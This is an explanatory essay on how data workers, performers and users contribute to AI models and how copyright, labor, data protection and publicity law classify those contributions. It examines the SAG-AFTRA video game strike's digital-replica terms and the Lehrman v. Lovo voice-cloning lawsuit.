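# Performance or data, authorship or labeling, work or feedback: how categories decide who is protected when people help build AI

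## What do people contribute to AI systems, and why does the name given to it matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, speak or animate a digital body learn from things that people have written, said, done or judged. Some of those people posted a web page years ago and have never heard of the system. Others read lines in a recording studio, write sample answers for a chatbot to copy, compare its replies for an hourly rate, or tap a thumbs-up icon. Here, "contributor" means any of these people, paid or not, and "data worker" means someone who earns money by producing, labeling, rating or checking data.

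People's rights over what they contribute to an AI system, including whether they can refuse, whether they are paid and whether any record names them, often depend on what a statute, a court or a contract calls the contribution. The same hour of effort can carry real rights under one description and almost none under another. Copyright protects the author of a work, and a click is probably not a work. Minimum wage laws protect employees, but many data workers have signed contracts that call them something else.

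In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classification systems ranging from medical codes to the racial categories of apartheid. They argued that for any particular person or group such systems "give advantage or they give suffering", and that people mostly stop noticing the categories once they are in place. In one of their examples, US immigration officials labeled some races and social classes as desirable residents, and the resulting quotas favored affluent people from Northern and Western Europe. Their chapter on the classification of nursing work is titled "What a Difference a Name Makes". Classification affects people who rate chatbot answers in much the same way, though the stakes are usually smaller.

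### What people supply to a chatbot

A developer first trains a model on an enormous quantity of existing text until the model can predict which word is likely to come next, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens (short chunks of text). Some of this text is machine-made, and the rest includes crawled web pages, licensed datasets and physical texts that the company acquired.

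The people who wrote the scraped text are surely the largest group of contributors, and they are hard to trace. Scraping software typically stores a page's domain, its address and the time of the visit. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) points out that there is no equally settled way to record who wrote the page. The paper counts the writing as billions of dollars' worth of uncompensated labor. "Labor" is a contestable name for it, since hardly any of these writers were working for an AI company at the time.

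A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later training stages, describes a large model prompted with a half-sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated text about a gambling statute and plant breeders' rights. The classic remedy is the demonstration, an example answer that a person writes for the model to imitate.

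The best-known early case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring 40 contractors based on a screening test. They were paid to write the demonstrations for a small dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, where a recurring notice told them that the company might train on what they typed.

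Developers now often train on millions of demonstrations, some written by people and some by machines, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Lambert thinks machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones at this stage, except on the hardest problems, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### How a choice between two answers trains a model

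Developers use preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a model on demonstrations so that it can hold a conversation, then fit a second model to people's choices between answers, and finally train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking (an exchange adapted from Lambert). The chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A tells the user to practice a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Reply B calls the situation stressful, suggests one quick run-through and then tells the user it's fine to rest. A data worker reads both and picks B. This choice is a preference comparison, and it may be all the worker contributes to this example.

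The second model, or reward model, turns choices like this into scores. It is usually a language model that the developer has adapted to read an answer and output a single number. If the scores of the two replies are a and b, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers B is:

exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Before training, the two scores might be equal, which puts the predicted chance that the worker prefers B at 50%. Since the worker chose B, training adjusts the reward model to raise B's score relative to A's. If the scores move to −0.4 for A and 0.4 for B, the predicted chance rises to about 69%. After training on tens of thousands of choices, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

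In the last step, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point, because the scores only roughly reflect what people want. A worker who preferred the warmer reply about the presentation may have slightly changed the tone of answers about job interviews and exam nerves, though nothing in those answers identifies the worker. Some developers skip the reward model and use a method called direct preference optimization, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the pairs, but the workers' part is the same.

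A small amount of this judgment can have a large effect on a model. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to rank several outputs at a time, and a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons. Labelers then preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers acknowledged that these preferences were mostly those of their own labelers and of the research team.

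A newer form of contribution is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a program uses to score an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses these checklists as the training signal, with another language model doing the scoring. The rubric writers in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) first read several answers to a request and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Without that step, a rubric for "improve my Spanish" would reward beginner vocabulary lists even when the context called for something else. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) stresses that rubrics are natural-language texts, and their exact wording can change the scores. A rubric therefore looks like a piece of writing, unlike a ranking, which looks like a measurement, although a developer can use either to steer the same model.

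The last contribution comes from ordinary users. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows side by side, or pick one of several pictures from an image generator. For users this is a brief interruption, but other people are paid to compare answers, and Lambert describes preference data as coming from a mix of paid employment and consumer usage. In its account of how it trained GPT-5.6, OpenAI groups together what "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

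### What people supply to a voice or motion model

*BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, that involved three groups of people. The researchers recorded 13 speakers in a Dhaka studio for about 28 hours each. They took another 23 voices from public speech datasets, whose speakers had consented under each dataset's own terms. They then paid 24 native speakers 15 dollars an hour to rate how natural the results sounded. The studio speakers read scripts that language models had drafted and people had checked.

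Models of human movement draw on an even wider mix. For *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025), a system that turns a written description into 3D animation, engineers at the Chinese company Tencent started with 12 million video clips and used software to find the people in them and reconstruct how their bodies moved. They added about 500 hours of motion capture (movement recorded by sensors or cameras) and animation made by professional artists for games. An AI model drafted captions for the movements, and people corrected the captions for the best material. Captioning is a form of annotation, which means attaching a judgment such as a tag, a score or a description to an item. Finally, judges compared 40,000 pairs of generated movements, and the team kept the 9,228 pairs with a clear winner.

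A passer-by in a video, a performer in a sensor suit, a game animator, a caption checker and a judge all helped to build one model. Tencent describes in detail how it cleaned the movement data but does not mention any terms agreed with the people filmed or recorded in sensor suits. Its credits have headings for artists, engineers and data staff, but none for performers.

### Five bodies of rules, and the category that opens each

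Five areas of law and professional ethics bear on these contributions. Each applies only if the contribution, or the contributor, fits a particular category.

Copyright protects works that have an author. The author, or whoever has acquired the rights, can allow or forbid copying and charge for permission, subject to exceptions whose application to AI training is disputed. The work must also be original, which is hard to judge for a ranking. Performers' rights protect performances, and publicity rights protect a recognizable name, face or voice. These rights mainly give people a say over recording and commercial use, and in some countries also a share of the money.

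Labor law protections depend on whether legal tests classify a person as an employee or an independent contractor. Employees get a minimum wage, limits on hours or extra pay for overtime, and usually a protected right to organize. Independent contractors generally get only what their contracts promise.

Data protection law applies to personal data, information that relates to an identifiable person, and gives people a record of that data and some control over it. In its notice on model training, Anthropic lists rights to see, correct and delete personal data and to object to its use, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. Workers can also use such rights to examine a workplace, as *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) does with the European Union's data protection regulation.

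Research ethics rules protect human subjects, roughly living people about whom researchers gather information. Subjects should give informed consent and be free to withdraw, and a review board often checks the plan beforehand. These rules bind universities and publicly funded projects far more than private companies, and researchers disagree about when they apply. Ahmed and colleagues obtained board approval for the study in which listeners rated synthetic speech. *Ready to Speak* (2026) also paid people to rate synthetic speech, in almost the same task, but did not go through board review, on the grounds that the task involved no personal information or sensitive content. Its listeners could still withdraw at any moment.

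### One person, four acts

Dana is a hypothetical freelancer. In the morning she records lines for a voice model. After lunch she writes an answer for a company's chatbot to imitate, then ranks four of the chatbot's outputs. In the evening, at home, she asks a chatbot for a recipe and clicks thumbs-up on the reply. The table shows which rules may cover each act, assuming Dana lives somewhere with a general data protection law.

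| Act | Copyright | Performers' and publicity rights | Labor law | Data protection | Research ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records lines | Disputed: the script is not hers | Likely, but disputed if the contract calls the session data collection | Disputed: employee or contractor? | Yes, if the voice can identify her | Disputed outside a formal study |
| Writes a model answer | Disputed: is it original, and who owns it? | No | Disputed: employee or contractor? | Yes, while it is tied to her account | Disputed |
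| Ranks four outputs | Disputed, with a weak claim | No | Disputed: employee or contractor? | Yes, while it is tied to her account | Disputed |
| Clicks thumbs-up at home | Very doubtful | No | Disputed: is it work at all? | Yes, along with the chat she rated | Disputed |

Data protection is the only area of law in the table that covers all four acts without much argument, but it doesn't entitle anyone to payment. She has a much weaker copyright claim to her ranking than to her model answer. Yet if Lambert is right about what companies guard, the ranking may be worth more to the buyer.

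### Who draws the line

Legislatures draw some of these boundaries by writing definitions into statutes. Courts draw others when they decide whether a worker was an employee, and they can disregard the label in the contract. Unions and employers also bargain over the boundaries. The US actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck against video game companies in 2024 partly over whether some movement work counted as a performance or as data.

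Most often, though, a company sets the boundary in standard terms that the contributor accepts. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that people who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Appen and ClickWorker work as independent "work providers". That label stands until someone challenges it, as some workers have. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes data workers who took legal action for professional recognition after losing their jobs. They objected only to the conditions, not to the work itself.

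Qualifying for one category does not bring the benefits of the others. Employees gain wage protection, but their employer commonly owns what they make, which gives them less control over how it is used later. An employed creative worker in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) said, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". A freelancer with no wage floor might be better able to refuse, depending on the contract.

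Documents covering the same recording can also permit different uses. The 13 studio speakers in BanglaBox signed consent forms that allow research use and prohibit commercial use. Ahmed and colleagues then released the whole corpus under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse the material commercially if they give credit. A company that reads only the license could reasonably believe that it may sell a product built on those voices.

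## When is recorded movement or speech a performance under a union contract?

In late July 2024 members of SAG-AFTRA stopped doing voices, stunts and other work for a group of large video game companies that included Activision, Disney, Electronic Arts and Warner Bros. Games. The union and the companies had been negotiating for more than 18 months over a new Interactive Media Agreement, the contract that sets minimum pay and conditions for performers in games. The strike lasted 11 months, and the main obstacle was AI rather than wages. Parvini (2024), in *Video game actor on strike doesn't want his performances to be considered just data*, reported that the companies had already offered a raise of 7% and a further 7.64% that November. Compounded, those raises come to 15.17%, the same increase that members received when they ratified the contract in July 2025. Much of the dispute over AI concerned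 whose recorded work counts as a performance that a company needs permission to copy.

### Movement as "data"

In motion capture, cameras record an actor moving in a suit dotted with markers, and software turns the recording into a moving skeleton that artists can give almost any body. Some sessions produce story scenes, while others produce a stock of walks, falls and punches that animators chain together to match what a video game player does with the controller. Jasiri Booker's parkour and breaking moves, for example, animate the title character in *Marvel's Spider-Man: Miles Morales*. Noshir Dalal, another performer, swung a sledgehammer so many times in one day of recording that he tore a tendon in his forearm.

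Generative AI gives studios a second use for that stock. Brian Smith, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Parvini that studios can now generate many animations automatically from past recordings, and can use movement recorded for one game as training data for a new character in another. A studio could therefore reuse a performer's old recordings instead of hiring them again, without telling them.

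The union complained that the companies' offer left out many of these people. Andi Norris, a movement performer on the union's negotiating team, said in Michigan Public's *AI is changing video games* that "they just consider us data". According to Norris, the companies would not count crawling over floors and walls as a creature as performance, so their AI protections would not cover it. The report said the companies had included "performance capture", which records voice and face performers, but not "motion capture", which records body doubles and other movers. Norris rejected the distinction and asked why a studio that wanted only motion would hire a performer at all.

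Cooling, speaking for the companies, replied that they had proposed consent and fair pay for "anyone employed under the (contract)" if a game used an AI reproduction or digital replica of their performance. The companies considered these protections as good as or better than those in the union's other entertainment contracts.

Both accounts could be true, because a promise about replicas of a performance does not protect someone whose recorded movement does not count as a performance, or whose copied movement does not count as a replica. The union's negotiators similarly told Parvini that everything depended on how the studios defined a "performer".

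The word "data" comes from the performers. Cooling's published statements do not apply it to movement, and the companies' final proposal uses it only in defining generative AI. That proposal excludes most movement work through a few qualifying phrases that look minor at first.

### The companies' final proposal

On May 9, 2025, the companies sent the union their *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), which SAG-AFTRA published. A week earlier the union had made a counteroffer, which SAG-AFTRA's *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) sets out clause by clause with commentary. Together, the documents show fairly precisely what the two sides still disagreed about.

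The proposal begins by preserving both sides' positions on "the scope of mandatory coverage", and under a later clause the agreement neither expands nor contracts the work it covers. The union had already accepted both provisions. Movement performers work under this contract and collect session fees, but the parties disagreed about how far its mandatory coverage extends and chose to write rules about AI without settling that.

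The new terms also add a payment for reuse, the Secondary Performance Payment. A company would owe it when it used a principal performer's recorded work in another of its games. (Principal performers are, roughly, everyone except background actors.) Voice recordings do not qualify, so this is in effect a payment for movement and facial work. For each session in which the performer recorded the material, the company would owe 125% of scale, the contract's minimum session fee, on top of the original fee. The rate rises to 135% if the company waits more than 90 days after the session to pay. The payment is due only once, and only for work recorded after the new terms take effect, so it does not cover the archives studios already had.

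SAG-AFTRA described the payment's purpose differently, as protecting performance-capture actors from complete displacement by generative AI, so it wanted the clause to cover reuse "by generating new Material". The companies' text omits those words. If a studio trains an animation model on a performer's old sessions, and the new game contains only what the model produced, the studio could argue that it has not used the recording "in" the new game. The union could answer that the phrase "results and proceeds" of a performance in the companies' text is broad enough to include a model's output.

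The proposal then lists "Processing Practices" for which a company needs no consent and owes no extra pay. Most are ordinary studio work such as noise reduction, pitch adjustment and color correction. The list also includes character rigging, which means fitting a skeleton to a digital body, and retargeting, which means transferring movement between skeletons of different proportions. Retargeting lets a studio turn a person's crawl into a monster's. During the strike, SAG-AFTRA had offered a separate contract to studios willing to accept its AI terms, and that contract's shorter list included neither rigging nor retargeting. By May 2 the union had agreed to the longer list.

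#### What makes a copy a "replica"

A vocal digital replica is a system that can generate new performances in the voice of a specific principal performer. To meet this definition, its makers must have created it primarily from that person's voice work under the contract, the company must use it in place of the performer, and the results must be "objectively identifiable" as that performer, "including in the role of a character".

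The visual version has the same conditions and also requires the new performances to be in "scripted cinematic content". The proposal does not define this term, but it most naturally means the story scenes that a game plays like a short film. Running, climbing and fighting under the player's control would not count. Dalal had told Parvini that players spend far more hours with the work of movers and stunt performers than with the scenes in which he acts.

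According to the union, the companies justified drawing the line there by saying that they lose track of individual performances during development, except for voices and visual performances in cinematics. The contract's category therefore follows the studios' record-keeping. It is hard to pay performers for movements that nobody logged, though a company could decide to log them.

The union made a large concession when it accepted that a replica must be identifiable. A chart of the two sides' positions from March 2025 shows that the union had by then accepted some recognizability standard but still disagreed with the companies over its wording (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The companies wanted a replica to be "readily identifiable as" a performer, while the union wanted it to be "attributable to" one, and proposed to prove this from "regular business records" such as the work contract. Under the union's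 wording, a monster that moved like Norris could count as Norris's replica because the paperwork showed whose movement it was. By May 2 the union had given up attribution and accepted "objectively identifiable".

The union still objected to two smaller phrases. The first was "in lieu of that Performer". The companies had pointed out in bargaining that games have long had expressive characters that no actor performed, and the union feared they would use this history to argue that a replica had replaced nobody. The second phrase restricted coverage to "particular" or "specific" roles, which might leave out performers whose characters have no names.

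#### Consent and pay

If a replica qualifies, the proposed terms require the performer's written consent, signed or initialed separately from the rest of the contract. The company must describe the intended use with reasonable specificity and disclose whether the replica will produce dialogue live while someone plays. It needs new consent to use the replica in a different game, and it may not collect that consent when it first hires the performer, except for games in a franchise it has identified. Consent continues after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without consenting, the company must ask the estate's representative or, failing that, the union.

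A strike suspends consent for the games being struck. The companies' April 30 offer would have required performers to pay back part of their money before consent was suspended. The union described this as paying to avoid becoming a digital strikebreaker. In the May 9 text, the companies seem to have replaced the repayment rule with a right to finish generating any material they had already paid for, but the published copy has lost its strike-out marks and runs old and new wording together.

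For a voice replica, the company must pay at least what it would owe under an existing scheme that counts lines of dialogue. An average line is ten words, and one monster noise or grunt of effort also counts as a line. For a visual replica, the company estimates in good faith how many days the performer would have worked in person and pays scale for each. A voice replica that generates dialogue live costs at least 750% of scale. Pre-production use, such as a placeholder while a game is in development, costs one scale payment and needs no consent if the performer has already worked on the franchise.

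The companies had also wanted a buyout that would let them make unlimited new material from a replica for three years, for at least 600% of scale. The union objected because, at that minimum, the buyout would pay the same as six sessions at scale, however much material the studio made. Since the studio would choose whether to offer the buyout, a performer without unusual bargaining power would get whichever was smaller, the buyout or per-session pay. A performer whose replica did two sessions' worth of work would be paid for two sessions, but a lead whose replica did 40 sessions' worth would be paid for only six. The union said that leads and some movement performers work 10, 40 or even 70 sessions on a game. The renumbered paragraphs in the May 9 text suggest that the companies had dropped the buyout by then.

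Weaker rules cover the "Independently Created Digital Replica", which a company makes mainly from work done outside this contract, or by typing the performer's name into a generative system. The company must get the performer's consent and bargain, but the contract sets no minimum price. SAG-AFTRA counted four "gates" that a performer had to pass to qualify for these protections: recent work under some SAG-AFTRA contract, the right kind of source material, the right kind of output, and recognizability. In its reading, a performer recognizable only by facial acting or movement would fail the last one, because only a voice or a literal likeness counts. It also objected that a studio could prompt a system with the name of its own character, get something that looked and sounded like the actor, and owe the actor nothing.

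Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a performer's replica and how it calculated the pay. Disputes go to an arbitrator from a list both sides agreed on, who can award only money and so could not order a studio to remove a replica from a game. The companies also acknowledge that generative AI that copies nobody in particular could affect employment, and they promise regular meetings about it.

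### What the members ratified

The sides reached a tentative deal on June 9, 2025, a month after the final proposal, and the union suspended the strike two days later. According to The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025), 95% of those voting approved the contract. Its term is partly retroactive, running from November 2022 to October 2028.

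Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* is a law firm's account of the full text, and most of the structure it describes matches that of May 9. The ratified agreement covers vocal and visual replicas, with visual replicas limited to scripted cinematic content. It exempts Processing Practices, including rigging, and "traditional AI" for tasks such as character animation. It requires specific written consent and a usage report within 90 days. Another law firm's account, Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), confirms that a replica must be "objectively identifiable" and must stand in for the performer, so the union did not get "in lieu of" removed. Prompting with the performer's name is still the only kind of prompting that either firm mentions.

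Some terms did change after the May 9 text, in which only a vocal replica made from work under the contract could trigger the minimum price for live dialogue. Davis+Gilbert report that the minimum now applies to independently created replicas as well, although their price is otherwise open to bargaining. The companies' test for separating the two kinds of replica had been whether a replica came "primarily" from work under the contract. According to Davis+Gilbert, even "de minimis" use of such work now puts a replica in the better-protected category, and the firm complains that producers have little guidance on what that means. Both changes help performers, mostly those with recognizable voices.

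GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* confirms that performers can suspend consent during a strike. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) also reports an exception for live dialogue already built into a game. None of these accounts mentions the buyout at 600% of scale.

The final terms also include the payment for reuse, which GamesBeat describes as compensation for visual performances that a company uses again in another game. GamesBeat does not give the percentages, but both sides' May drafts had 125% and 135%, so the final figures are probably the same. The published accounts do not mention any settlement of the argument over who is covered.

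"Objectively identifiable" still has no definition. The law firm Davis+Gilbert advises its clients, who are mostly on the producers' side, that an AI performance built from someone's likeness "appears to be exempt" if nobody could objectively identify the person in the finished game, but it warns that the union may dispute particular cases. Without a definition, it is unclear who has to do the identifying, and players, colleagues and a forensic voice analyst could easily give different answers.

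### One performer, three uses

Suppose an actor named Mara works on a game as a principal performer. She spends one session voicing a smuggler and two in a sensor suit, and the studio pays her 3S for the three sessions. The studio then does more with the recordings. The table's voice rates come from accounts of the ratified agreement, and its reuse rate comes from the May drafts.

| What the studio does | Is new consent necessary? | What it owes Mara beyond the 3S |
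| --- | --- | --- |
| Generates 900 new lines in her recognizable voice | Yes, in writing, for this use | 3S (one session fee per 300 lines) |
| Lets the smuggler chat live with players in that voice | Yes, and the consent must mention live dialogue | At least 7.5S |
| Retargets her movement onto a monster in the same game | No | Nothing |
| Uses that movement again in a second game | No | 2.5S if it pays within 90 days of the sessions, otherwise 2.7S |

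SAG-AFTRA's *Interim Interactive Media Agreement Wage Table*, from the contract the union offered during the strike, lists a rate of $1,102 for a four-hour voice session. If S is $1,102, the 900 lines cost the studio $3,306 and reusing the movement costs $2,755 or a little more.

The studio pays nothing extra for the monster because the May drafts list retargeting as a Processing Practice. If the studio also had a model generate attacks that Mara never performed, that would go beyond simple retargeting. The new movement would probably still fall outside the definition of a visual replica, because the attacks happen in gameplay and the creature doesn't look like her. Mara might have a better argument if the studio put the monster in a story scene. The definition includes a performer who is identifiable "in the role of a character", so if players knew her as the monster, she could say that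 a new scene with the monster was a new performance by her. An arbitrator would have to decide whether recognizing the character counts as recognizing the performer.

The payment for the second game does not depend on recognition. It is the only line in the table where Mara's movement earns more money, and she has no say in what that game is.

### The film and television contract

Film actors have had rules about digital replicas since the contract that ended their 2023 strike. Its strictest terms applied to replicas made with the performer's physical participation, typically by scanning. When producers built a replica from existing footage instead, they had to get consent and bargain over pay, with no minimum. The successor agreement, which SAG-AFTRA members ratified in 2026, addresses replicas made without a scan and pay for independently created ones.

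The more important difference between the 2023 film contract and the games contract is how they treat characters that resemble no real person. The film contract called them "synthetic performers", meaning digital figures that pass for human actors but are not recognizable as any real person. A producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain. The games contract defines copies of specific people and, for everything else, provides only the acknowledgment and the meetings.

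The 2026 film agreement goes further. The union presents it as "strongly favoring human performances", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports. Its rule on synthetic performers depends on whether one brings "significant additional value", a phrase the agreement does not define. The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*, quoting the agreement's summary, reports that if the union and the producers cannot agree on the use of a synthetic, the union can go to an arbitrator, who can award damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned in the part. This gives the union some leverage even when no member could show that the synthetic was a copy. Producers still have room to argue that nearly any synthetic qualifies, since saving money is a kind of value, and a few early arbitrations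 may do more than the text to define the phrase.

### Recognizability and the people who move

A test based on recognition suits voice actors fairly well. A studio that clones a well-known voice usually wants players to recognize it, so the contract covers the copies the studio has most reason to make. Anyone who plays the game can check the result without access to the studio's files. SAG-AFTRA gave a similar reason for accepting the test, saying that it wanted only to protect performers affected by the output, not to police companies' inputs.

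A stunt double's job is to pass for someone else, and a creature performer's job is to look inhuman. The better they do these jobs, the less likely anyone is to identify them, and the weaker their claim under the contract. But the harm that movement performers described during the strike doesn't depend on being recognized, because a studio that can generate a month of creature movement from two old sessions has no need to book the performer again. In 2024, Booker asked that companies "at the very least" inform performers and let them consent. The settlement doesn't require either for most of the work that made him worth hiring.

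Attribution through business records would have come much closer to meeting that request. SAG-AFTRA noted in its March chart that its animation agreement already uses this standard, which makes sense because cartoon characters don't look like the people who voice them. The standard is harder to apply to movement than to a voice. One second of a character's run may blend several people's recordings, and a model trained on hundreds of performers draws a little on each of them, so deciding whether a given monster is attributable to Norris could be very difficult. But the companies already know whom they hired for each session, and they have to keep some track of where the results go in order to pay for reuse.

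A company can weaken that obligation by paying the 125% at the time of the session. It then spends a total of 2.25S for a day of movement, can use the recording in any later game, and has no reason to track where the material is used. The union called the payment "an in-perpetuity buyout" but accepted it in principle, on condition that it could verify later use.

Movement performers gained from this because a session of movement now has a resale price even if no one can recognize the mover. Ben Prendergast, who voices a character in *Apex Legends*, had a different worry in 2024. He told Parvini that someone could use his recorded data to build a nine-foot character that sounded like him and fought its own battles, and he would find out only when the game came out. Under the ratified terms, the studio would have to ask him before using his recognizable voice in that way, but not before using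 the way he fights.

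## What does the law protect in a voice or a body's movement?

A performer who takes a job through a freelance website usually has no union contract and must rely on general law and any messages exchanged with the client before the recording. US federal law offers little protection. The fullest test so far is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a suit by two New York voice actors who found copies of their voices for sale. In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken dismissed most of their federal claims but let several claims under New York law go ahead.

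Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) decided a motion to dismiss, for which the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy. Most of what follows is therefore unproven allegation, though Lovo confirmed one central part when it told the actors' lawyers that it had made two "fictitious characters" from their recordings.

### Two jobs on Fiverr

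In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" contacted Linnea Sage on Fiverr, a site where freelancers sell services, and asked her to record test scripts for radio ads. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the user answered that they were for internal use only and "will not require rights of any sort". She delivered the recordings and received $400. According to the suit, tomlsg was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo, which sells software that reads text aloud in a choice of voices.

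The following May another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Paul Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes". Lehrman asked the user to guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other project and to confirm that nobody would reuse them in a different order. The user agreed to both. Lehrman delivered 104 recordings for $1,200.

In July 2023 the two heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes in which the host interviewed a chatbot that sounded just like Lehrman. "We needed to pull the car over," Lehrman said in the BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward*. They then found that Lovo was offering subscribers a voice named "Kyle Snow" that sounded like him and one named "Sally Coleman" that sounded like her. The suit alleges that Kyle Snow had been the software's default voice since 2021. Lovo replied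 that its use was "fully permissioned" and that neither voice was popular.

### Why copyright covered the recording and not the voice

Sage and Lehrman registered copyrights in their recordings. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating, rearranging or remixing the actual sounds in it. But under Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner has no claim against someone who independently records other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the originals. So a band with the rights to a song can record a cover that sounds exactly like the hit version.

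If an actor records the line "The sale ends Sunday," a company needs permission to play the recording in an advertisement or to cut it up and rearrange it into "Sunday, the sale ends." But a company that hires an impersonator to read the line doesn't infringe the copyright in the recording, no matter how good the impression is.

Oetken treated Lovo's software, Genny, like the impersonator because it produced new clips that mimicked the pitch, tone, timbre and breathiness of the two voices, and nobody alleged that it had reproduced an original recording. The actors were in effect asking for copyright in "their voices qua voices", which are too abstract for copyright to protect. When Lehrman asked about reordering the scripts, he was guarding against splicing, an older technique that copyright already covers but that voice cloning doesn't need.

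One copyright claim survived in full. Lovo played part of Sage's real recording beside the cloned version in a 2020 pitch to investors, and put the presentation on YouTube. Under Fiverr's terms, people who buy a voice-over must pay for a larger package to use it in commercials or broadcast advertising, and Lovo conceded that it had not bought one. So Sage had a stronger copyright claim over a few seconds of her real recording than over years of sales of a copy of her voice.

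She might not have had even that claim on a site with different terms. Fiverr's general rule gives the buyer all intellectual property in delivered work, but Oetken found it plausible that a separate paragraph on voice-overs overrode that rule and left the actors with their copyrights.

### Why the trademark claims failed

The actors also sued under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids misleading people about who makes or endorses a product. Lovo argued that a voice can never work like a trademark, but Oetken disagreed. Courts have long let celebrities sue over fake endorsements, and he saw no reason to treat a voice differently from a face.

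The difficulty was that a trademark shows buyers where a product comes from, whereas clients who hire Sage or Lehrman are buying the voice itself. Oetken compared the case to an earlier one about a baseball calendar that included photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth's daughters lost that case because, although everyone recognized him, the photographs showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

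He also imagined a new actor who happens to sound like Lehrman. The Lanham Act doesn't require intent to copy, so on the plaintiffs' theory Lehrman could probably sue the actor for speaking in their natural voice. A false advertising claim also failed, because Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones and its allegedly false promise of "full commercial rights" concerned licensing, which this part of the Lanham Act does not cover.

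### What New York law did cover

New York's Civil Rights Law has a short provision, in sections 50 and 51, against using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo's main defense was that the legislature had added a rule on digital replicas of dead performers in 2021, which implied that the living had no such protection. Oetken answered that the living already had it. New York's highest court had held in 2018, in a suit by the actor Lindsay Lohan over a video game character, that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait". (Lohan still lost, because the character wasn't recognizably her.)

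He thought the need was greater for cloned voices because a company can use a small sample to make a clone "capable of saying anything, forever." Lovo also could not avoid the law by giving the clones invented names.

Whether the claim was filed in time was a closer question. The law gives plaintiffs one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had first published the voices long before that. But a new publication restarts that period, and Genny produced new clips whenever a customer typed something, so Oetken let the claim proceed. The clones fell outside copyright because every clip was new, and that same fact may have saved the publicity claim.

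The consumer protection claims survived because Lovo had sold subscribers full commercial rights to the voices, even though a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advertisement could face a suit from Lehrman. Customers therefore got less than they paid for, and the actors could sue as competitors who had lost work because of that promise.

The contract claim depended on the Fiverr messages. In New York, a contract that cannot be completed within a year generally has to be in writing, and a promise never to use a recording commercially has no end date. Lovo objected that the messages did not name it as a party. Oetken held that chat messages can count as writing and a screen name as a signature. Lehrman's habit of asking careful questions before delivering his files probably helped him more than his copyright registration did.

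The fraud claim failed, even though the actors alleged that Lovo had lied to them from the start. New York measures fraud damages by what the victim lost, not by what the victim would have earned from an honest deal, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price.

### Training, and the bankruptcy

The question with the widest consequences was whether Lovo had infringed copyright by training on the recordings. At first the actors said that Lovo had used their voices for training, but did not explain what training is. Oetken dismissed the claim but invited them to try again, and they did so within three weeks.

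Pollock Cohen, the actors' law firm, sets out the new theory in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (2025). Lovo allegedly turned each recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, and trained a neural network to produce matching sound. The firm did not know which of two training methods Lovo had used. In one, a network generates speech, a second network classifies it as human or generated, and the first is trained to make the second misclassify its output. In the other, the system is adjusted to assign the original recordings the highest possible probability. The firm argued that training by either method meant copying the recordings hundreds of thousands of times or more.

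Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) replied that a chart contains no "actual sounds", so making one cannot infringe a sound recording. The actors compared the conversion to digitizing an analog recording, which does not remove its protection. Their argument seems stronger, because the statute also covers copies that recapture the sounds "indirectly". But the usual spectrograms for speech discard some of the signal, and software has to fill in the rest when it turns them back into audio, so a court could find that the resulting audio only resembles the original recording.

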